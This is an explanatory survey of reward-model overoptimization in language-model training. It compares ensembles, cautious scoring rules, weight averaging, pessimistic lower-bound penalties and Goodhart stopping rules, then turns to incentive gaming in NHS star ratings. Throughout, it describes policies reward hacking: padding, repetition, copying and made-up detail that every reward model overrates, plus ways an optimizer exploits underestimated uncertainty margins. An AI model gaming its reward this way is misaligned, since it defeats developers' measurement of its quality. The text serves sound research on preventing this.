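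| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.97 |

Four of the five models score B below A, but the fifth gives B 6.0, perhaps because B contains something that only this model overrates. This high score is enough for B to win under the mean, but A wins under all the other rules.

The minimum and the median protect against different mistakes. The minimum is too high only if every model overrates the answer, but a single model that underrates a good answer can make it too low. If one model had mistakenly given C a score of 1.0, C would have come last under the minimum. With five models, the median stays within the range of the three sound scores even if the other two are far too high or too low.

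The effect of the variance penalty depends on its weight, and B still beats A if the weight is below about 0.11. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The standard deviation only doubles, so a weight on it carries over from one scale to another.

The variance penalty can also lower an answer's result when one of its scores goes up. If the fifth model had given B only 3.0, B's result would have been 1.62 instead of 0.78. This is useful when the high score is a mistake, but a policy can also gain by changing an answer so that its highest score falls, even if that score is correct.

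Now suppose that C is a bad answer with a true value of 1.0, and that all five models reward its flaw, such as confident detail that the writer made up. C wins under every rule. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is unavoidable, because lowering an answer's true value and raising every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. The five scores for C therefore fit a good answer that the models judge correctly just as well as a bad one that they all overrate by about 2 points, and no rule that uses only the scores can separate the two cases. A penalty on disagreement probably steers an optimizer towards flaws like this one, because they incur no penalty.

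Detecting the flaw requires evidence from outside the ensemble. One noisy outside judge is not enough to measure the shared error, because its own mistakes look exactly like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent, and suggest pairing an exact test with a separate language model. Two language models may not be an adequate pair. The scores of two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school-level mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where no exact test exists, there may be little to check the ensemble against.

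### The first test of cautious rules

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in language-model training. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and answered everyday instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labeled the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of these labels at random to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. They trained five proxy models on the same data, mostly at 44 million parameters each. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

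With best-of-n sampling and no label noise, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With label noise, they raised it by about 75%. When labels were noisy, the gold score peaked and began to fall under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules.

These tests went no further than 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. Even this took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. The researchers also found overoptimization hard to observe in this range without label noise, so the noise-free runs were an easy test for the ensembles.

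The gains also look smaller in direct comparisons. With noisy labels, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The answer picked by the ensemble beat the one picked by a single model 57.8% of the time with the mean, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance penalty.

Combining the scores cautiously mattered more in reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder. With noisy labels and proxies of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single model 50.8% of the time, hardly better than chance, while policies trained with the variance penalty beat the single-model policies 59.0% of the time. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. Disagreement between the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, compared with 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving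 towards answers that some of the models overrated.

Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty constant of 0.01, both rules prevented it with almost no loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a constant of 0.2, which kept the policy close to its starting point and left it with a much lower gold score. The ensemble runs also stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little.

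In one sample question, the policies were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated in sentence after sentence that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules named the same airport without the repetition, but one put it 43 miles from the city and the other about 70, when the real distance is about 14.

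### Why human preference data gave weaker results

The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons did better than single models but still rewarded lists, padding and copying. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that, in those experiments, a simple average of the scores often did about as well as rules that used the models' disagreement.

One likely reason is the kind of mistake in the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so a long answer was as likely to win wrongly as a short one. According to Ramé and colleagues, each training run memorizes such mistakes differently, which produces scores like those for answer B. Human mistakes usually favour a particular kind of answer, as when the hurried labellers rewarded copying. Every model trained on such labels can learn the same preference, which produces scores like those for answer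 C.

Another is how the researchers measured success. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so any feature it overrated counted as quality. Experiments on human data have an outside standard, so they can reveal a flaw that every reward model shares.

Using evaluators from different companies did not prevent overoptimization either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained to solve school mathematics problems, with four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as evaluators. The reward was the average of the logarithms of each evaluator's probability of answering "Yes" when asked about a solution. Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious, because one evaluator with a probability near zero pulls the average far down. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator,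 and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, with five reward models choosing among 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. On 120 test problems, the mean picked a correct attempt 12 times, and the minimum and the variance-type penalty each did so 13 times. The best single model did so 9 times, and a perfect judge would have done so 44 times. A difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better. The small language model that wrote the attempts got only 3% of them right, so the test was unlikely to reveal differences between the rules.

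Another of their rules, covariance weighting, gives each model a fixed weight, chosen to minimize the variance of the combined error. A model gets a lower weight if its errors tend to repeat those of the others. This rule also picked 13, but it was the only alternative to the mean that did not overstate the value of its picks more than the mean did. The designer needs trusted labels to estimate the weights, and any shared error the labels miss stays in the result.

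### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times as much memory and computation as one. Researchers have tried several ways to get the same benefit with fewer resources.

An ensemble can be a single shared network with several output layers, or heads, instead of several full models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared network of 1.3 billion parameters with three full models of that size, using the minimum score in both cases. Policies trained with the two ensembles reached similar gold scores, and both did better than policies trained on a single model. The shared network needed only one pass through the training data, while each of the three full models had three.

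The heads share the same representation of an answer, so if it gives too much weight to length, all of them probably will too. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement was a weak guide to error in models that started from the same pretrained network. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that this had to do with the study's summarization tasks, and that the method works better with open-ended instructions. They also suggest that using more than a few heads may add more noise than useful variety.

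Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of added parameters, allow somewhat more variety, and the designer still stores little more than one model. But the adapters change the computation inside the network, so every ensemble member needs its own pass to score an answer. *UMM-RM* also describes *mixture-of-experts* reward models, in which a router picks a few specialized parts of the network for each prompt. When fewer parts score an answer, a cautious rule has fewer scores to compare.

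*Weight averaging* reduces compute the most. In WARM, the method of Ramé and colleagues, the designer fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averages their parameters into one model. Averaging usually ruins neural networks that were trained separately, because their parameters do not correspond to one another. It works here because fine-tuning from a common pretrained model keeps the parameters close together. It therefore fails for models that were pretrained separately, which were the most useful kind in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

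Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy trained on an average of six reward models beat a policy trained on the best single one 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten delayed the collapse of the reward but did not raise its peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. WARM also beat an ordinary ensemble that averaged scores, but the researchers could include only two models in it. The same large language model that had labelled the training data judged these comparisons, so they could not reveal its biases. WARM also scored better under a larger reward model with separate pretraining.

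Ramé and colleagues analyze a simplified network in which each training run learns to use a certain feature of the text with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their parameters, as WARM does, gives it a weight proportional to p². A quirk that one run in ten learns therefore gets 0.1 of its full weight when scores are averaged and 0.01 when parameters are averaged. But if every run learns to reward length, p is 1 and length keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably keep a bias that all the runs share.

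| Design, with five members | Models to store | Passes to score one answer | Can use a cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| One network with five heads | about 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One network with five adapters | about 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Average of the parameters | 1 | 1 | No |

An averaged model gives a single score, so it can't show when its members would have disagreed. This matters little if the mean does as well as the cautious rules, but the mean did clearly worse in noisy reinforcement learning, which suggests that it sometimes matters a lot.

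### Combining scores for different qualities

The proxies discussed so far all estimate the same objective, but developers also combine scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or for the separate criteria of a rubric. If they add the scores, an extremely high score on one quality can offset a failure on another.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers. The first would beat the reference answer with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and the second with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Reward-model scores are logarithms of the odds, so the summed scores tie at 4.4, with 2.2 + 2.2 for the first answer and −0.2 + 4.6 for the second.

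One proposal is to convert each score into the probability of beating the reference, then add the logarithms of these probabilities. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the chance that the answer beats the reference on every count if the judgements are independent. The first answer gets 0.81 and the second 0.45, so training favours the first by a factor of about 1.8.

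The conversion also reduces the reward for extreme scores. If an answer beats the reference with probability 0.99, raising this to 0.999 makes the answer about ten times as likely under a policy trained on raw scores, but only about 1.01 times as likely after the conversion. An answer with a shared flaw, like C, would still win, but the policy would gain little by exaggerating the flaw. The fixed bonus for salespeople in Manheim's example has a similar effect.

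In experiments with Google's smallest PaLM 2 model, policies trained this way were better on the two qualities combined than those trained on the sum of raw scores, whatever the KL penalty. The sum usually produced policies that lost on one quality or the other. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have missed errors that came from the data.

Giving an important quality more weight in the reward does not always protect it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to write formal descriptions of processes. The syntax score, which measures whether a description obeys the rules of its notation, was 0.662 when syntax had 60% of the weight in the reward and 0.926 under the reward used for comparison. With the 60% weight, the policy collapsed into a narrow range of outputs, most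 of which broke the rules. Weighting failed completely with Llama and partly worked with Qwen, so a designer would have to check the score for each quality separately after training.

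## Scoring by a lower confidence bound

A penalty on disagreement between reward models misses any flaw they all share. A more general approach is to estimate how far each option's score could be from its true value, and subtract that margin from the score. The result is a *lower confidence bound*, and a variance penalty across an ensemble is one way to approximate it.

Scoring by a lower confidence bound suits a decision maker who cannot gather more data. If she could ask people to judge the strangest answers, that would be better. But in best-of-n sampling, the reward model is already trained, and nobody will label a thousand candidates before the user sees one.

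### The guarantee and its premise

Let t(a) be the true value of option a, x(a) its estimated value, and G(a) the margin. Suppose that x(a) is within G(a) of t(a) for every option. The designer picks the option c with the largest x − G, and the best option is a*. Three steps show how much she can lose:

- t(a*) is at most x(a*) + G(a*), because the estimate is within the margin.
- x(a*) − G(a*) is at most x(c) − G(c), because she picked c.
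- x(c) − G(c) is at most t(c), because the estimate is within the margin.

The first line is equivalent to t(a*) ≤ [x(a*) − G(a*)] + 2G(a*). By the other two lines, the part in brackets is at most t(c). So t(a*) − t(c) ≤ 2G(a*), and she loses at most twice the best option's margin.

If she had picked the option b with the largest estimate, the same reasoning would bound her loss by G(a*) + G(b). The margin G(b) could be huge, because a poorly understood option can easily have the highest estimate. Subtracting each option's margin before choosing removes G(b) from the bound, which then depends only on how well she understands the best option, even though she doesn't know which one it is.

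For example, suppose a typical answer scores 1.0 with a margin of 0.2, and an odd one scores 2.5 with a margin of 2.0.

| Answer | Score | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Odd | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Odd, with the margin underestimated | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With the right margins, the designer picks the typical answer. If she underestimates the odd answer's margin, she picks the odd one and believes it is worth at least 2.0, when it may be worth only 0.5.

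The premise has to hold for every option because optimization selects the options where it fails. If each margin is large enough 95% of the time, about 50 of 1,000 will be too small. About half of those belong to overrated answers, which still score too high after the subtraction and are therefore more likely to win.

Guarding against random noise takes a fairly small margin. With normally distributed errors, a margin of about 2 standard deviations covers a single option 95% of the time. Covering 1,000 options at once takes about 4.1, and a million takes about 5.5. But these figures assume that the designer knows the standard deviation for each option. If she measured it on ordinary answers, it may be far too small for kinds of answers that are new to the proxy, and multiplying it by 4 or 5 may not be enough.

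### Learning from data that cannot grow

The idea comes largely from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns to make decisions from data that somebody else has already collected, such as hospital records. In online reinforcement learning, the algorithm can try things out, so designers often add a bonus to the value of poorly understood actions to encourage exploration. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) turns that bonus into a penalty.

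Jin and colleagues distinguish two difficulties with fixed data. The records may contain little about the best course of action, or a poor course of action may have done well in them by luck. Suppose that 1,000 patients received treatment A and 70% recovered, while three patients received treatment B and all three recovered. B has the higher estimate, but if the margin is 1/√n for n patients, the lower bounds are 0.67 for A and 0.42 for B, and the doctor picks A. Pessimism removes the second difficulty, which corresponds to G(b) above. It can't remove the first, which corresponds to G(a*), and they prove that no other method can either.

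When decisions follow one another, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It values an action at its estimated reward, plus the estimated value of the situation it leads to, minus the margin. Each reduced value feeds into the step before it, so a path that leads to poorly recorded situations is already marked down at the first step. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues show that this is close to the best any algorithm could do with the same data, with a gap that depends on the number of features and steps. They assume only that the records come from the environment in which the algorithm will act, whereas much of the earlier theory also required the records to cover every action well.

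The size of the margin matters as well as its sign. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two formulas for it. The simpler one uses the range of possible outcomes, and the other uses how much outcomes actually vary. Suppose a problem has 100 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so totals lie between 0 and 100. After 100 trials of an action, the simple margin is roughly 100/√100 = 10. If the totals have a standard deviation of 5, the variance-based margin is roughly 5/√100 = 0.5. A designer using the first formula would needlessly reject many good actions.

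Human comparisons of answers are also fixed data. Developers usually fit a reward model to them by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If an answer appears in only one comparison and wins it, a higher score for that answer always makes the recorded choice more probable, so fitting pushes the score up as far as the model allows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that choosing the top-scoring answer under a maximum-likelihood reward can fail. A pessimistic version comes close to the best possible performance if the comparisons are informative enough about the answers a good policy would give.

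### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

These proofs leave open where a margin for a language model's answer should come from. Nobody can count how often an answer has occurred, since almost every long answer is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. Their method, which they call *caution*, works as follows:

1. They freeze a trained reward model and choose one of its internal layers. For any prompt and answer, this layer produces a list of numbers, or *features*, that the reward model uses on the way to its score.
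2. They sample ordinary answers from the policy and train a separate, smaller network, the *predictor*, to produce the same features from the same text. This takes prompts but no human labels.
3. For each new answer, they compute the features with both networks. The squared distance between the two results is the uncertainty score. It tends to be small for text like the predictor's training examples and larger for other text.
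4. They put the uncertainty and the reward on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, and select the answer with the highest result.

The name Caution refers to *curiosity*, an older technique that rewards an exploring agent for reaching places where a predictor fails. Caution penalizes the same kind of failure. Scoring an answer takes roughly twice as much computation as using the reward model alone, but the parts can run in parallel.

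Yu and colleagues tested the method with best-of-n sampling, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and counting an answer as good only if it was correct. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two test sets were MATH-500, with harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, with reasoning problems from outside mathematics. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

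| Test set | Reward model alone | Uncertainty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, scoring by a lower confidence bound raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak, compared with 7.7 points for the reward model alone. Choosing the best of 512 samples applies only about 5.2 nats of optimization, so accuracy could fall further with more samples.

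The columns for selecting by uncertainty alone are more surprising. This rule ignores the reward model's score and picks the answer whose features the predictor reproduces best, which is roughly the most ordinary one. On GSM8K it was 0.8 points behind the full method at 512 samples. It was 1.8 points ahead on MATH-500 and 11.1 points ahead on BigBench-Hard, where it had twice the full method's accuracy.

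Yu and colleagues attribute this to the problems being much harder than those the reward model was trained on. On such problems, it relies on superficial signs of quality, such as long explanations, and systematically selects wrong answers. The predictor was also outside its training data, but it at least favoured answers of a familiar kind.

The combined score on BigBench-Hard was therefore not a valid lower bound. With valid margins, the penalty would have cancelled the overrating of the answers that the reward model wrongly favoured, but the margins were too small, as in the last row of the example with the odd answer. A heavier penalty would have helped, but only by reducing the influence of the reward model's score, and the best result came from ignoring that score completely. A penalty can thus protect a designer from a bad proxy without getting any useful information from it. Until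 somebody checks the answers, she cannot tell this case from one in which the proxy is useful.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem asked for the difference between how much laundry two people do. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model ranked first a long, step-by-step solution that reached the wrong result and did not present it in the requested format. With the uncertainty penalty, that answer fell to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably triggered the penalty. If so, the penalty lowered the rank of a wrong answer because it looked unusual, and it might have done the same to a correct answer with the same formatting flaw.

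Larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of small ones but led to lower accuracy at 512 samples (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). A predictor that is too good also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so it no longer flags them. Predicting the features of a random network, as older curiosity methods do, worked much less well, with a best accuracy of 74.9%.

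Yu and colleagues also prove that penalizing unfamiliar answers beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model. Answers are points in a high-dimensional space, and the reward model is accurate on the familiar dimensions and arbitrarily wrong on the rest. Under best-of-n, the loss relative to the best answer keeps growing as n rises. With a suitable penalty on distance from the familiar dimensions, the loss stays below a fixed limit. The proof uses the same three-step argument as above.

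This proof relies heavily on two assumptions. First, the penalty weight exceeds a threshold that depends on how wrong the reward model is in the unfamiliar dimensions, which the designer does not know. Second, the true reward depends only on the familiar dimensions, so an answer is never good because of something unusual about it, and the main drawback of caution cannot arise.

### A penalty during training

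The experiments with cautious scoring cover only selection, but reinforcement learning applies stronger optimization. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalize unfamiliar answers during training, using a reward model they built for the purpose.

The reward model passes each answer through an *information bottleneck*, which compresses it into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and computes the score from that list alone. Training rewards the model for predicting human choices and penalizes it for any other information the list retains about the answer. In principle, this removes features that don't help predict the choices, such as irrelevant details of style.

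Miao and colleagues then compared answers from policies before and after reinforcement learning. They asked GPT-4 to flag answers that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic, and treated these as reward hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged answers lay far from the starting policy's answers in the compressed space, while the trained policies' other answers lay close to the starting policy's. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

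Their training method subtracts a multiple of this distance from each answer's reward. They use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. For example, if ordinary answers vary widely in length but hardly at all in how often they repeat a sentence, a few repetitions increase the distance more than a few hundred extra words do.

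GPT-4 also judged the results. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty won, tied and lost against policies trained in other ways.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward model, no penalty | 28.2, 47.6, 24.2 | 39.2, 44.5, 16.3 |
| Same reward model, KL penalty | 57.0, 30.0, 13.0 | 30.0, 45.8, 24.2 |
| Ensemble scored by its minimum | 45.5, 37.8, 16.7 | 51.3, 33.8, 14.9 |

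The distance penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where the new reward model alone still left some hacking. On helpfulness prompts it added little, because there was little hacking left to prevent, but it didn't make the answers worse. The KL penalty hurt the answers much more there, because it penalizes even harmless rewording, while the distance penalty applies only to changes that show up in the compressed space.

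GPT-4 both identified the hacked answers and judged the winners, so the evidence covers only flaws that GPT-4 recognizes. The three kinds of hacking on its list are also easy to spot. An answer with a well-written false claim would not have counted as hacked, and the experiments do not show whether it would be an outlier.

Miao and colleagues claim that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The comparisons do not determine the weights exactly, so a region of weights is plausible. Pessimism means scoring each answer by the least favourable weights in that region. This score equals the ordinary score minus a margin, which is large when an answer is extreme in a direction that the comparisons give little information about. If the comparisons vary in the same directions as the starting policy's answers, the margin is proportional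 to the Mahalanobis distance.

The equivalence assumes that the features average zero over ordinary answers and that both answers in every comparison are independent draws from the starting policy. In the experiments, the comparisons came from existing Anthropic datasets, while the starting policies were trained on a different set of conversations. Two answers to the same prompt are also probably more alike than two independent draws. The comparisons may therefore contain less information about some directions than the starting policy's answers suggest, and the margin in those directions would be too small. Miao and colleagues also set the size of the penalty by trial and error instead of deriving it. The derivation therefore explains why the penalty has a sensible shape but does not guarantee that the penalized score lies below the true value.

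### Uncertainty about the objective

A margin can also account for uncertainty about what the true goal is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) examines when to stop optimizing a proxy if the designer knows only that it is somewhat similar to the true reward.

They study small decision problems, such as moving through a grid, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each position. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each position, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's total reward is how far its point lies in that direction. They measure how similar two rewards are by the angle between their directions, after removing differences that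 don't affect which policies are better. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it, still gaining proxy reward. With each new face, its path turns further from the proxy's direction and it gains less proxy reward per step. At some point, sliding further may reduce the true reward.

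Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward points θ degrees away from the proxy on the side opposite the movement, at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. The true reward falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer can measure cos φ, which is the proxy gain per unit of movement as a share of the largest possible gain, so she should stop when it falls below sin θ.

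If she believes that θ is at most 30 degrees, she can continue while the gain is above sin 30°, or 0.5, of the maximum. She can therefore follow a face at 40 degrees to the proxy, where the gain is 0.77 of the maximum, but has to stop at a face at 70 degrees, where it is 0.34. If θ could be 90 degrees, she cannot start at all. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point is the best one along the path for the worst true reward within the angle. They also give a version that, instead of stopping, subtracts from the objective a penalty for the part of a policy's frequencies at right angles to the proxy, weighted in proportion to tan θ. This has the same form as a lower confidence bound, with the penalty as the margin for uncertainty about the goal.

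Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and randomly generated problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the problem. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. About four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, so the rule often stopped optimization that was still raising the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues point out that continuing past the stopping point would raise most of the rewards within the angle and lower almost none of them.

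They constructed each proxy from the true reward, so they could calculate θ. A designer would have to estimate it, for instance by asking experts to score a sample of behaviour. If her estimate is too high, she stops too early and loses some reward, and if it is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Applying the rule also requires the frequencies of all the actions, which are hard to estimate in large problems. For a language model, where every possible text is a separate position, the rule is probably more useful as an explanation than as a procedure.

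### What caution costs

The guarantee at the start of this section limits the loss to twice the margin of the best option, so it allows a large loss if the best option is unusual and has a wide margin. The odd answer in the example could be worth as much as 4.5. If so, a designer who picks a typical answer worth 0.8 loses 3.7, which is within the 4.0 that the guarantee allows. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in offline learning, where a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high.

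This may matter more over time than in any single choice. An employer who scored applicants by a lower bound would favour people from the universities it usually hires from, because it knows less about everyone else, and so would never collect the evidence that could change its mind. A developer who trains each new reward model on a cautious policy's answers has the same problem. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the worst-case calculation to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, which avoids the problem but requires someone who can supply that information.

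The weight of the penalty is also hard to set. Yu and colleagues varied it on GSM8K from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (uncertainty alone). Accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. They conclude that the method needs no careful tuning, which is fair for GSM8K. But on BigBench-Hard uncertainty alone did far better than the combination, and they acknowledge that the weight should be higher where the reward model is less reliable. To set it, a designer needs correct answers from the domain in question, which she lacks when she relies on a proxy.

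Miao and colleagues set the weight without such answers. They measure the share of a policy's answers that are statistical outliers in the compressed space and choose the smallest weight that keeps this share low. In their tests this weight was 0.1, which also gave the best win rate. However, the outlier share is based on the same distance that the penalty reduces. A heavier penalty lowers the share whether or not the answers have improved, so the share cannot be used to detect a flaw that the distance misses.

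An optimizer can also exploit errors in the margin, because underestimating the margin raises the lower bound (the score minus the margin) as much as overestimating the score by the same amount. Suppose 1,000 options have the same score and the same correct margin, and the designer's estimates of the margins vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The option with the highest lower bound is then the one with the smallest estimated margin, which is on average about 1.0 too small.

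Training could exploit the margin more thoroughly than selection does, since it can move the policy towards text that the uncertainty score wrongly rates as familiar. Both language-model methods compute unfamiliarity from the reward model's features, so they cannot detect differences that those features don't capture. An invented statistic in an otherwise ordinary paragraph may therefore incur almost no penalty, just as an ensemble barely penalizes an error that all its members share.

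## Using several measures at once in public services and firms

Several reward models can score the same answer without affecting one another, but when people's work is measured in several ways, time they spend raising one measure is time they cannot spend on the others. A designer who combines measures of teachers, hospitals or sales staff therefore has to consider where their effort will go, as well as how accurate each measure is.

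### Why rewarding one task draws effort from others

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic argument that when workers have several tasks, a reward also shifts their attention between them. Most earlier models gave each worker a single task, so a stronger reward could only produce more of it. One of the paper's main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests capture basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking.

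Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage spends 10 hours a week on basic skills and 10 on reasoning because she cares about both. If she gets a bonus for one of them, she spends 8 more hours on it and, because she is more tired, 4 fewer on the other. Let an hour on basic skills be worth 1 to the pupils. The last three columns of the table show the value of her week to them if an hour on reasoning is worth 1, 2 or 3.

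| Pay | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Reasoning worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Bonus for basic skills | 18 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Bonus for both | 14 | 14 | 28 | 42 | 56 |

A bonus for basic skills would probably raise test scores in every case, but it helps the pupils only if an hour on reasoning is worth less than two hours on basic skills. Bonuses for both basic skills and reasoning do best in every column, but the school has to pay for the extra hours and needs a way to measure reasoning.

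Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus when only one task is measurable, which is (v − cw)/(1 + N). Here v is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and w is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Each unit of effort added to the measured task takes c units away from the unmeasured one, and c is 0.5 in the example. N grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. If cw is larger than v, the best bonus is negative. But a worker can often lower her measured performance without effort, and then the best choice may be no bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

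In Holmström and Milgrom's extreme case, a worker doesn't mind which task she does, so even a small bonus for one draws all her attention to it. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common, because the homeowner can measure the delay but not the builder's care. These bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers find it easier to specify and check quality.

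Adding a poor measure of the second task does not solve this problem. If the worker can shift her attention freely between the tasks, she does both only when an extra hour on either pays the same. A strong reward for the well-measured task therefore requires an equally strong reward for the badly measured one. That would make her pay depend heavily on luck, so the designer may have to weaken both rewards.

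An employer can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if she has two workers, she should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give the other the remaining tasks, with weaker incentives. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking, if the two can be taught separately.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food contracts as evidence consistent with the theory. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. Franchisees also benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for this year's sales is less likely to make them neglect it. Other explanations may also fit this pattern.

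### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the English National Health Service (NHS) gave each of its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services, an annual rating of zero to three stars. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, a few of them "key targets" and the rest part of a wider scorecard. Managers of badly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal, and highly rated trusts earned more autonomy.

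Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

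The other countries of the United Kingdom had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned admission to hospital, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

But trusts supplied much of the data behind their own ratings, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually as times get longer. Some records instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had entered times of eight to nine minutes as under eight. The share of emergency calls that trusts classified as life-threatening also varied, from under 10% to over 50%.

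Hospitals met the emergency targets in several ways that did little for patients:

- They drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the period in which the government measured waits.
- Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other emergencies.
- One target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

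Waiting lists were also unreliable. The National Audit Office found nine trusts that had adjusted their lists improperly, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In spot checks of 41 trusts, another auditor found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three.

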